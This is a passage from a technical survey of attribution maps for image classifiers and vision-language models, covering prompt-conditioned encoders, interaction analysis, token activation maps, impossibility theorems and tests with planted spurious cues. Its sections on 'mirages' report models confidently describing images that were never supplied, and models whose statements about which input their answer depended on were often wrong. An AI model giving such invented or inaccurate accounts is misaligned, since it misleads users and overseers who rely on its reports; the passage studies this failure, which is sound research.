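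More recent methods still focus on video. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) uses a single forward pass to trace the information in a recurrent model's final state back to the video tokens that supplied it. In *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026), Grad-CAM maps of a heart-ultrasound model were diffuse in the encoder and closely matched a heart chamber in the decoder. Maps from successive layers of a feedforward network can differ in the same way, so this difference doesn't show that the later layers sharpened the early ones.

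### Text inside the image encoder

Most vision-language models encode the image before the text can affect the encoding, so the encoder's activations for a given image are the same for every prompt. Anyone can check this by running one image with two prompts and subtracting the activations. The prompt can still influence the answer later, including through language priors.

de Vries, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *Modulating early visual processing by language*, built an early exception. They took a trained ResNet-50 and let a question about the image adjust the batch normalisation in every block. If z is a channel's normalised activation at some position, the output is

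(γ + Δγ) × z + (b + Δb)

The network has already learned the scale γ and the shift b, and a small added network computes changes to them, Δγ and Δb, from the question. An activation z then becomes (γ + Δγ)z + b + Δb. With γ = 1, b = 0 and z = 1, setting Δγ to 0.5 raises the output from 1 to 1.5. Setting Δb to 0.3 instead raises it to 1.3, but also adds 0.3 at every other position in the channel, including blank ones, where a heatmap would show activation that came entirely from the question.

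When De Vries and colleagues used the question to adjust scales and shifts in a vision model, accuracy on a set of questions about photographs rose from 58.05% to 60.82%. Tuning the same scales and shifts without the question reached only 58.98%, so the content of the question mattered. Adjusting the early layers added little. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 56.12% with no adjustment, 58.29% with adjustments in the last two of the four stages, and 58.56% with adjustments in all four. De Vries and colleagues still recommend adjusting every stage for the best results. *Modulating Bottom-Up and Top-Down Visual Processing via Language-Conditional Filters* (2020) makes a stronger case for early language input, reporting that on two other tasks it helps a model relate words to low-level visual cues.

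SteerViT, a recent system from Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, adds text to a trained vision transformer, usually DINOv2. In every other block, each patch token Z gains a weighted mixture of vectors computed from the prompt:

Z ← Z + tanh(g) × CrossAttention(Z, prompt)

The gate g starts at zero, so training begins with the original model. The original weights stay fixed while the added layers learn to predict which patches belong to an object described in the prompt.

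The image determines how the prompt's vectors are weighted, but the mixture contains only text information. The token for a patch of blank wall could therefore contain information about a fruit bowl because the prompt mentioned one.

To test SteerViT, Ruthardt and colleagues used an image editor to add small objects to photographs of six kinds of scene. Given a kitchen with a fruit bowl, for example, a model had to find another kitchen with a fruit bowl among 495 pictures, a fifth of them correct. DINOv2 succeeded 43.7% of the time and SteerViT 96.0%. Every picture in a search had the same prompt, so adding the prompt's information to each one couldn't have distinguished them. SteerViT must have used the prompt to bring out information from the image. When the prompt named the wrong object, accuracy fell by 48.3 points, to about 47.7%.

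These results don't show that the early layers changed much. A version that added the text only after the last layer still reached 93.3%. A comparison of activations with and without a prompt also showed that the DINOv2 version stayed close to the original until the final blocks. Early text mattered more for recognising particular objects from detailed descriptions, where the score was 58.1 with text throughout the encoder and 36.6 with text only at the end. It also mattered more with other encoders. With MAE, for example, retrieval accuracy was 74.9% with text throughout and 41.0% with text only at the end.

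The prompt also changes the heatmaps. On collages of four photographs, a score for how well the [CLS] token's attention matched the named object rose from 14.3% to 50.2%. The pixels hadn't changed, so the shift came from the prompt. SteerViT's own object maps call for more caution. Their scores add up to 1 across the patches, so some patches must score above zero even if the named object isn't in the picture. Setting the gates to zero restores the original encoder, so it's easy to measure what the prompt changed in any layer.

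### Crossing images with prompts

Standard attribution methods have no unique way to divide credit between an image and a prompt when their effects multiply. Suppose the image supplies x = 0.3, the prompt supplies p = 3, and a fruit-bowl feature's activation is x × p = 0.9. Gradient × input gives 0.9 to the image and 0.9 to the prompt, while Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives 0.45 to each. A map that treats the prompt as fixed gives all 0.9 to the image.

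Running every image with every prompt can separate their effects. Here, removing the bowl lowers x to 0.1, and asking about a blender lowers p to 1.

| | Prompt "fruit bowl" | Prompt "blender" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl present | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Bowl removed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

An activation of 0.3 could mean that the picture contains a bowl or that the prompt mentions one, so you can't tell which from a single run. For the top-left cell, the overall average is 0.4, and having the bowl in the picture and naming it in the prompt each add 0.2, for a total of 0.8. The remaining 0.1 is the interaction, which depends on the combination of image and prompt.

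In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) developed this calculation for model outputs, but it works equally well for an internal activation. For each image-prompt pair, they add the image's average over all prompts to the prompt's average over all images, then subtract the overall average. They prove that the results are the closest approximation, in squared error, that contains no interaction between image and prompt.

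In a check of the method on artificial data whose labels depended on both inputs together, removing the interaction between the inputs reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions designed to require the image, a transformer's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. But on six of seven tasks based on social media posts, removing the interaction changed fewer than 5% of the best model's predictions. So a model that can combine text and images may hardly do so in practice.

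The split depends on which images and prompts the researcher includes, since they determine the averages. It also depends on the scale. In the table, the "fruit bowl" prompt triples the activation whether or not the bowl is there, so the interaction would vanish if we took logarithms first. For these reasons, it is best to report the four original numbers with the split. A full comparison of 500 images and 500 prompts takes 250,000 runs, but four runs are enough to check one suspicious heatmap.

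The same design works for feedback if we compare feedback on and off instead of the two prompts. If we treat the first time step as "off", feedback raised the probability of "square" in Pang and colleagues' model by 0.478 for inward-facing shapes and 0.200 for outward-facing ones. The difference of 0.278 is the part of the increase that depended on which way the shapes faced.

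## When a model answers in words, does a heatmap show that the answer came from the image?

An image classifier's logit depends only on the image and the trained weights. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, also takes in the question and the words it has already written. Any of these can lead to an answer that seems to describe the image. A heatmap can show which pixels mattered more than others, but it usually doesn't show how much the image mattered compared with everything else.

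### How an image becomes part of a text

Most vision-language models have three parts, which Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the picture into patch tokens. A small network called a projector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the image tokens and the question as one sequence and writes the answer one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In Qwen2-VL, the model they studied, each image token covers 28 × 28 pixels.

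At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token,

p(yₜ | I, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where I is the image, q is the question and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the answer so far. Each token can take information from earlier tokens in the sequence but not from later ones. The image tokens come before the answer, so the answer's words can't change them. Except in systems like SteerViT, the question can't change the image encoder's output either.

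The probability in this formula need not depend much on I. A model asked "What colour is the banana?" might give "yellow" a probability of 0.90 without a picture and 0.95 with a photograph of a yellow banana. The photograph adds little, yet a heatmap rescaled to run from 0 to 1 would still have its brightest spot on the banana. Earlier words can also make the next word likely whatever the picture shows, as "a plate, a knife and a" does for "fork".

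### Describing images that aren't there

In the extreme case, a model answers with no image at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image or mentioning that it was missing. They called a response a mirage if it neither pointed out the missing image nor expressed uncertainty, and used GPT-5 to judge this. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. For most of them, the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence.

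The descriptions were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This figure overstates how much the models got from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 was right 43.8% of the time without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing among five options would get 20%. With that 20% subtracted from both scores, the model still kept 57% of its advantage over chance.

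To see how well a model could do from text alone, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading vision-language models, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written, which are no use for treating a patient. The result seriously undermines the benchmark, but it doesn't mean that the radiologists were worse at reading X-rays.

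To find questions that a model can answer without the image, benchmark designers often tell it that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when told to guess than when asked the question as if an image were there, so this check can miss some of these questions. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the two prompts put the model into different modes of reasoning, but say they haven't identified the mechanism.

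### One answer with its image

When a model scores well on a benchmark without images, the score is poor evidence of visual understanding. That result shows much less about a particular answer the model gives with an image present. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with images and 60 without. It may still have used the image for all 80 and answered from the question alone only when there was no image. The two scores therefore don't show how many of the 80 answers ignored the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image, so it compares each answer with the one the model gives when the image is missing.

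That comparison is more informative when the answers differ. If removing the image reliably changes the answer, the image affected it. If the answer stays the same, the image may have had no effect, or the image and the question may each have been enough to produce it, as with the two dogs in the deletion example.

A benchmark can avoid some of this ambiguity by dropping every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. When Asadi and colleagues did this to MicroVQA, 240 of 1,042 questions remained and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. It isn't fair to compare the lower score with random guessing, which would score higher, because GPT-5.1 had got all the remaining questions wrong without images. If it had ignored the images and repeated those answers, it would have scored zero. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute.

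### Later models

Studies of newer models suggest the problem has continued, although its size depends on the questions. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57.3–75.0% for 14 models. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 35.5% of questions correctly with images and 21.0% without. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports accuracies of 57–94% with images and 49–60% without.

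Other questions are almost impossible without the picture. On the 522 tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% normally and 6.6% when the researchers removed the images and other media. But a model that fails without the image may still answer as if it had one. When one question asked what had created a muddy channel and what visible evidence supported the answer, GPT-6 Astra described exposed roots, uprooted trees and broken logs, even though it had no image. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that one of the strongest models of late 2026 can still produce a mirage.

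Training can reduce the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a two-stage method that cut mirage rates on blank or wrong images from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1% across ten base models. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images from the right field, such as an unrelated scan. The trained models also sometimes declined to answer when the image was valid.

### Why the map for "fork" highlights the plate

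A caption contains many words, and each one can have its own heatmap. The simplest way to make one is to apply class activation mapping to the language model's vocabulary. If F(p) is the language model's last-layer vector for the image token at position p, and w is the set of output weights for the word "fork", the map is

A(p) = ReLU(F(p) · w)

In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed that when a caption mentioned a plate before a fork, the map for "fork" also highlighted the plate. They attribute this to interference from the earlier word.

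The formula doesn't include the earlier words, and the image tokens can't take information from the answer, so the raw map for "fork" would be the same if the model had never written "plate". More likely, patches showing a plate score highly for "fork" because the two words are closely associated. This fits the researchers' statistics, in which more closely related words tended to have more similar maps.

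Whatever the cause, their method, Token Activation Map (TAM), estimates the overlap and subtracts it. It first averages the maps of all the earlier words, giving more weight to words whose own vectors score highly for "fork":

E(p) = Σₖ rₖAₖ(p) / Σₖ rₖ

Here Aₖ is the map for earlier word k and rₖ is its weight, which is zero for an earlier "fork" so that one map for "fork" doesn't erase another. TAM then sets the multiplier s to minimize Σₚ (A(p) − sE(p))², subtracts sE from A, and keeps the positive values. A filter also removes isolated bright specks.

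Suppose the picture has two patches and "plate" is the only earlier word with any weight. The best multiplier is s = (3 × 1 + 4 × 3)/(1² + 3²) = 1.5.

| | Fork patch | Plate patch |
|---|---|---|
| Raw map for "fork" | 3 | 4 |
| Map for "plate" | 1 | 3 |
| Map for "plate" × 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Difference | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Final map for "fork" | 1.5 | 0 |

On photographs captioned by Qwen2-VL-2B, TAM raised the average overlap between the maps and the objects' true outlines from 21.2% to 27.4%. A combined score, which also penalises highlights for words such as "the", rose from 30.1% to 39.1%. Across seven models, the combined score rose by 5.5 to 11.0 points.

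Li and colleagues state that these scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The subtraction could make a map less faithful. If the model wrote "fork" partly because it had detected a plate, the plate's pixels supported the word, but the subtraction removes them from the map.

They argue that tests that mask part of the image don't suit these models, because the model may then write a different sentence. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, get around this by making the model process its original words again. They block attention to the image tokens in one region and measure how much each original word's probability falls:

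Δ = log p(yₜ | I, q, earlier words) − log p(yₜ | I without the region, q, earlier words)

They then scored how well different maps predicted these drops in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. TAM scored 0.69, close to the 0.71 for a version of LRP adapted to transformers. Average attention weights scored 0.40, not far above the 0.31 for random maps. So TAM's maps contain information about what affected each word, although Li and colleagues evaluated them by how well they matched objects.

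The test keeps the earlier words fixed, so it misses any effect that passes through them. If the plate's pixels led the model to write "plate", and that word then made "fork" likely, blocking the pixels won't reveal the connection. The blocked image tokens may also contain information from other patches, as in any vision transformer.

Some words have no obvious place in the picture. Fanelli and colleagues applied TAM to Qwen2-VL-2B's descriptions of 1,000 paintings. The brightest tenth of the patches held 30.3% of the map's total for concrete objects, 28.2% for details such as the artist's name, and 25.9% for moods. These differences are small, and a spread-out map is hard to interpret because it can have more than one explanation. For "van Gogh", it could mean that the model identified him from brushwork across the whole canvas, or that it recognised a famous painting and recalled who made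 it.

### Familiar pictures with a detail changed

Removing the image shows what a model can do without it. Changing one familiar detail in the image is a better test of whether the model relies on that detail when the image is present, because the image and the model's learned expectation then support different answers.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and asked "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered animals they were right 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of their wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. Across seven kinds of task, including logos with an extra stripe and flags with a missing star, average accuracy was 17.05%. Telling the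 models to answer only from what was visible raised average accuracy by less than two percentage points.

The question never names the animal, so the models could settle on "two" for a bird only by using the picture. The expectation therefore came from training, but the image triggered it. In a simplified model, the body and the legs each add to the score for "two" minus the score for "three":

| Picture | From the body | From the legs | Total | Answer |
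|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chicken | 4 | 1 | 5 | Two |
| Three-legged chicken | 4 | −1 | 3 | Two |
| Three legs, body hidden | 0 | −1 | −1 | Three |

A faithful map of the three-legged chicken would give high positive scores to the body and negative ones to the legs. If the program drew absolute values, it would highlight the whole bird, and a viewer might conclude that the model had counted the legs.

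The real models behaved somewhat like this. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from the altered pictures, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of answers that matched the expectation fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

The researchers also looked for where the model lost the leg count. They trained linear classifiers on the internal vectors of a small model called LLaVA-OneVision to tell five-legged from four-legged mammals. The classifiers were right 95.26% of the time on the image encoder's output and 89.08% on the last layer of the language model. The full model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than chance, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

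Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it. This is probably partly right. But an image generator had added the fifth legs, so the linear classifiers may have picked up traces of the editing. The full model was also right only 65.52% of the time when telling four plain rectangles from five, so it counted poorly even where it had no strong expectation to overcome.

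Molmo-72B can mark each object's position before counting. When it did so on the altered animals, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with 49% overall. It didn't always choose to point, so the questions where it pointed may differ in difficulty from the rest.

Newer models have improved on these pictures, but not evenly. *SABRE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on the full benchmark, which includes yes/no questions. The best of the original five models had scored about 20% on the counting questions and 30% on the yes/no ones. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), which used a separate set of altered pictures, reports that GPT-5's counting accuracy fell from 93.2% on the originals to 15.1% on the altered versions, and that 84.5% of its answers followed the expectation.

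The most recent results are more encouraging. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 on pictures that defy common sense. Among the pictures selected for a cropping experiment, each model answered from expectation instead of the image only two to four times, too few for the experiment to work. The questions weren't about counting legs, so the results don't show whether the same models would get the three-legged chicken right.

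### The right region and the wrong answer

People often inspect attention maps to check whether a model attended to the right part of the image. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared such maps with boxes that people had drawn around the evidence for each answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the language model's early layers gave most of their attention to the text. Later layers, from about 16 to 26, concentrated on small parts of the image that tended to match the evidence, even when the answer was wrong. Other model families showed the same pattern.

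The researchers describe these models as perceiving the evidence without using it, which attention weights alone can't establish. Their follow-up experiment is better evidence that the highlighted regions matter. When they used the late-layer attention to emphasise those regions in the image and asked again, accuracy improved. But the emphasis also makes the rest of the picture less prominent, so part of the gain may come from reducing distractions.

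*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports mismatches between attention and correctness in both directions. In about 15 of 100 failures by LLaVA-1.5, attention was concentrated on the right object. For example, the model could attend only to a chair and still answer "No" when asked whether there was a chair. In about 22% of correct answers, attention was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. Keeping only the answers with focused attention would therefore discard some correct answers and let some wrong ones through.

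### Asking the model which input it used

A vision-language model can also explain its answer in words, for example by stating that the text alone was enough. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) checked such statements against what the models did. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, only one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. Each model answered, predicted what it would answer with both inputs, and stated whether the input it had was sufficient. The researchers then supplied the missing input and compared the answers.

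The table gives the median across models and conditions.

| Task | Predicted changes | Actual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres from a plot summary and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Whether a function is even or odd, as text and image | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network, as text and image | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions, with six camera views split in two | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answers changed. The film figure is partly due to strict scoring, which counted adding or dropping one genre as a change, but a looser rule still gave 62.9%. In the function and network tasks, both inputs contained the same information, so it was reasonable for the models to predict no change. Their answers changed anyway because they didn't read the two formats equally well.

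For the films, when a model's answer included a warning that the input was insufficient, the warning was usually right. In the median case, 77.6% of those answers changed once the researchers supplied the other input. But only 13.9% of the film answers that changed had included this warning.

The models' statements about inputs they already had were also unreliable. When the models had both the plot summary and the poster, their answers implied that the text alone would have been enough for 48.8% of films. When the researchers ran them on each input separately, the text reproduced the answer given with both inputs, and the poster did not, for 25.5% of films. Neither input alone reproduced that answer for 38.0% of films, while the models' statements implied 14.3%.

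Asking for an explanation can change a model's answer, which could inflate these gaps. Javadov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the eight open-weight models, using the same prompt before and after restoring the input. Actual changes still exceeded predicted ones in at least 60 of 64 combinations. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, but two small ones gave similar results with it.

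The driving questions came with labels showing which camera views contained the evidence. When a model's statements singled out one half of the views, it was the correct half 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% when the model's behaviour singled out one half. So a model can be good at naming where the evidence is while being wrong about what its own answer depended on.

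## How can one test whether a given attribution misleads?

A method's mathematical guarantees don't remove the need to test individual maps. This applies even to Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, whose scores add up exactly to a change in the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a user can't infer from this kind of guarantee how the model behaves near a given image.

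### What the scores can't guarantee

The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and the common version of SHAP have both properties. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, and the common version fills in missing pixels without regard to the remaining ones.

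Suppose a user wants to know whether brightening pixel j slightly would raise the output. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, g₀ and g₁, for pixel values between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ, and tries to tell from the scores alone which one the model has. Specificity is the lowest probability of a right answer across all models that follow g₀, and sensitivity is the same for g₁. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

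specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering g₁ gives 0 and 1, so guessing already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight on pixel values outside the range in question, as a black baseline does for any pixel that isn't nearly black. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that follow g₀ or g₁ inside the range and straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can behave this way.

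An example with one pixel shows how the proof works. The pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the baseline is black, and the question is about brightness values from 0.7 to 0.9. Each model below is piecewise linear.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.7 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 0.9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Flat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Falling | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

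With only one pixel, completeness forces the score to equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. All three models therefore get 0.5, and the user can't tell from the score whether brightening the pixel would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The proof builds such models for any pair of behaviours by adjusting the slope outside the range until the scores match. Linearity extends the argument to many pixels, because the other pixels can have their own functions without affecting this pixel's score.

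A score of zero can also mislead. If the rising model's output at black were 0.5 instead of 0, the pixel would score zero even though changing it would still change the output.

The plain gradient at 0.8 is 2, 0 and −2 for the three models, so it distinguishes them, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to answer this kind of question for small enough changes. But the score of 0.5 correctly shows what happens in all three models if the pixel turns black, which the gradient doesn't. The theorem therefore shows that complete scores can't be used to answer questions about small changes without further assumptions about the model, not that the scores are wrong.

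The theorem also describes the worst case, which might not arise in trained models. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images, then shifted single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance at predicting which direction of shift raised the output and identifying the pixels that mattered most. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on images, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data. Single pixels are a harsh test because people usually read an attribution map by region, but the results give no reason to think that training solves the problem.

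### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model enough times to answer it. To find out whether a pixel matters within a distance δ, a user can try n random values in that range and see whether the output moves. If the output never changes faster than L per unit of brightness, and the pixel can change it by at least ε, the probability of detecting this is

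1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, so there is a 92% chance that at least one of five runs will detect it. A pixel without an effect never changes the output, so the test produces no false alarms.

The researchers calculate that testing ten pixels at once with over 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000 runs, since the random values must land near the right combination of all ten. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could search every way of changing a thousand of them. Most claims don't require such a search. For example, testing whether replacing a dog's ear with plain fur lowers a unit's activation takes two runs, one on each picture.

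The answer applies only to the network tested. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features without ties. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to scores adding up.

Caraker and colleagues' proof, which they checked by computer in the Lean language, is short. Suppose pixels a and b are almost always equal. One training run might produce the model y = 2a and another y = 2b, with practically the same predictions. Any ranking that stays the same for both models is wrong about one of them. They suggest averaging each pixel's importance over 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie. This is useful for learning what the data support, but a tie describes neither model.

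Their theorem concerns a feature's overall importance across a dataset, so it doesn't rule out a faithful map of one image for one fixed network. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so a map that passes a test on one network may be wrong for a retrained copy.

### Planting a false cue

Researchers can test whether attribution maps reveal a model's mistakes by training a model to make a known mistake. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a classifier on birds against sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. The classifier then correctly sorted 97% of pictures of sky or bamboo alone, so it had learned to use the background.

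Researchers used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that gave all the credit to the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored about 0.07. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 when the researchers weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the empty background. This easier comparison is weak evidence, because an edge filter would probably do well too, since the bamboo in the background has the same edges with or without a dog in front of it.

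Most of the maps highlighted the background, but this didn't lead people to reject the model. In a user study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw dog photographs, the model's predictions and one kind of map, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale.

| Map shown | Median rating, sound model | Median rating, model that relied on backgrounds |
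|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps didn't highlight the part they expected, but some still recommended the model. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people may behave differently when they can't judge the predictions themselves.

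Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether attribution maps can reveal a cue that nobody is looking for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of pictures in datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs.

A "spurious score" measured each network's reliance on the cue. The score is the share of pictures that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added, among pictures that the network didn't already assign to that class. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and networks that scored below 0.1 for every cue counted as sound.

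The table shows the SSIM between attribution maps for tagged pictures and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A method that reflects the model should score high when the network relies on the tag and low when it doesn't.

| Method | Hands, relies | Hands, sound | Knees, relies | Knees, sound | Dogs, relies | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
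| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The differences are mostly small, and for gradients on dog photographs the sound network scored higher. The sound networks may still have responded slightly to the tag, because the spurious score counts only changes in the predicted class. Even so, a highlighted tag is poor evidence that a network relies on the tag, which agrees with what Clark and colleagues found for watermarks.

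A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, so the researchers also checked whether maps of untagged pictures would reveal that the network was faulty. With guided backpropagation, the maps from faulty and sound networks were fairly similar (SSIM of 0.64 to 0.75). With the other three methods, the maps differed more (0.32 to 0.42), but nothing in them indicated a tag. A reviewer also rarely has a sound copy of the network for comparison. The background blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

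In this paper's user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers, and researchers warned one group about possible false cues. The median rating for the faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned. The maps made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. Only the warned participants who used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, so someone has to think of the false cue, here a tag, before testing for it.

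*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown false cues. The later user study by Achtibat and colleagues also had a better result for maps of individual concepts.

Once someone suspects a particular cue, the spurious score is more useful than any of these maps. It directly measures the model's reliance on that cue by counting the predictions that change when the cue is added.

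### Adding noise to the object or the background

Researchers can also test directly without planting anything, if they know where the object is. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues introduced RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the main object and of attributes such as floppy ears and wheels. They added random noise to either the object or the background and measured each model's accuracy.

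Some models tolerate noise better than others, so the researchers used a relative measure. If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā is the average of the two, relative foreground sensitivity is

(a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

The measure divides the gap between the two accuracies by the largest gap possible for their average, so it runs from −1 to 1. For instance, accuracies of 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background give 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does.

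All the models were over 90% accurate on clean pictures, but their relative foreground sensitivity varied widely. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values, which surprised the researchers. Yet the area highlighted by Grad-CAM overlapped the object to a similar degree, on average, in all the models. Someone comparing the models by their maps would have missed a large difference in how they responded to the background.

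This doesn't prove the maps were wrong. The overlap measure reduces each map to a highlighted area and discards how the scores vary inside it. Noise is also only one kind of change, and adding it to the background may disturb activations on the object as well as hide useful scenery. But the result is a good reason not to substitute overlap for a direct test. The ResNet result also complicates Shah and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes gradient maps cleaner, since a cleaner map evidently doesn't mean the model depends less on the background.

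The maps were still useful for finding cases to investigate. When Moayeri and colleagues sorted pictures by how little of the attribution fell on the object, they found pictures of ships in which the maps highlighted the water and pictures of birds in which the maps highlighted branches.

In a search for internal features that match an attribute, one feature near the end of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 seemed to respond to dogs' floppy ears. On new pictures, its Grad-CAM map overlapped the outlined ears with an average score of 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Each feature at that point in a ResNet-50 is the average of one channel in the last convolutional layer. If Grad-CAM uses that layer, the map is just the channel's activations, enlarged. It shows where the feature was active, but one would have to change the ear to find out whether the ear activated it.

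### Testing one claim step by step

Suppose a researcher has an attribution map that supports the claim "this early feature responds to the dog's ear". The following procedure tests it.

1. State the claim as an intervention. Here, it could be that replacing the ear, and nothing else, lowers the unit's activation by much more than replacing a similar region elsewhere. Decide what counts as "much more" before running the test.
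2. Choose the unit, its layer and its position, and check its receptive field. If the field is 20 pixels wide and the ear is 60, the unit can respond to only part of the ear. The attribution should start from this unit, before the ReLU.
3. Choose a replacement picture, such as a rug about the same colour as the dog, and use it both as the map's baseline and as the source of the replacement pixels. Otherwise, the map and the experiment will answer different questions.
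4. Write down the change that the map predicts for each edit. For methods such as Integrated Gradients, this is the sum of the scores in the replaced region.
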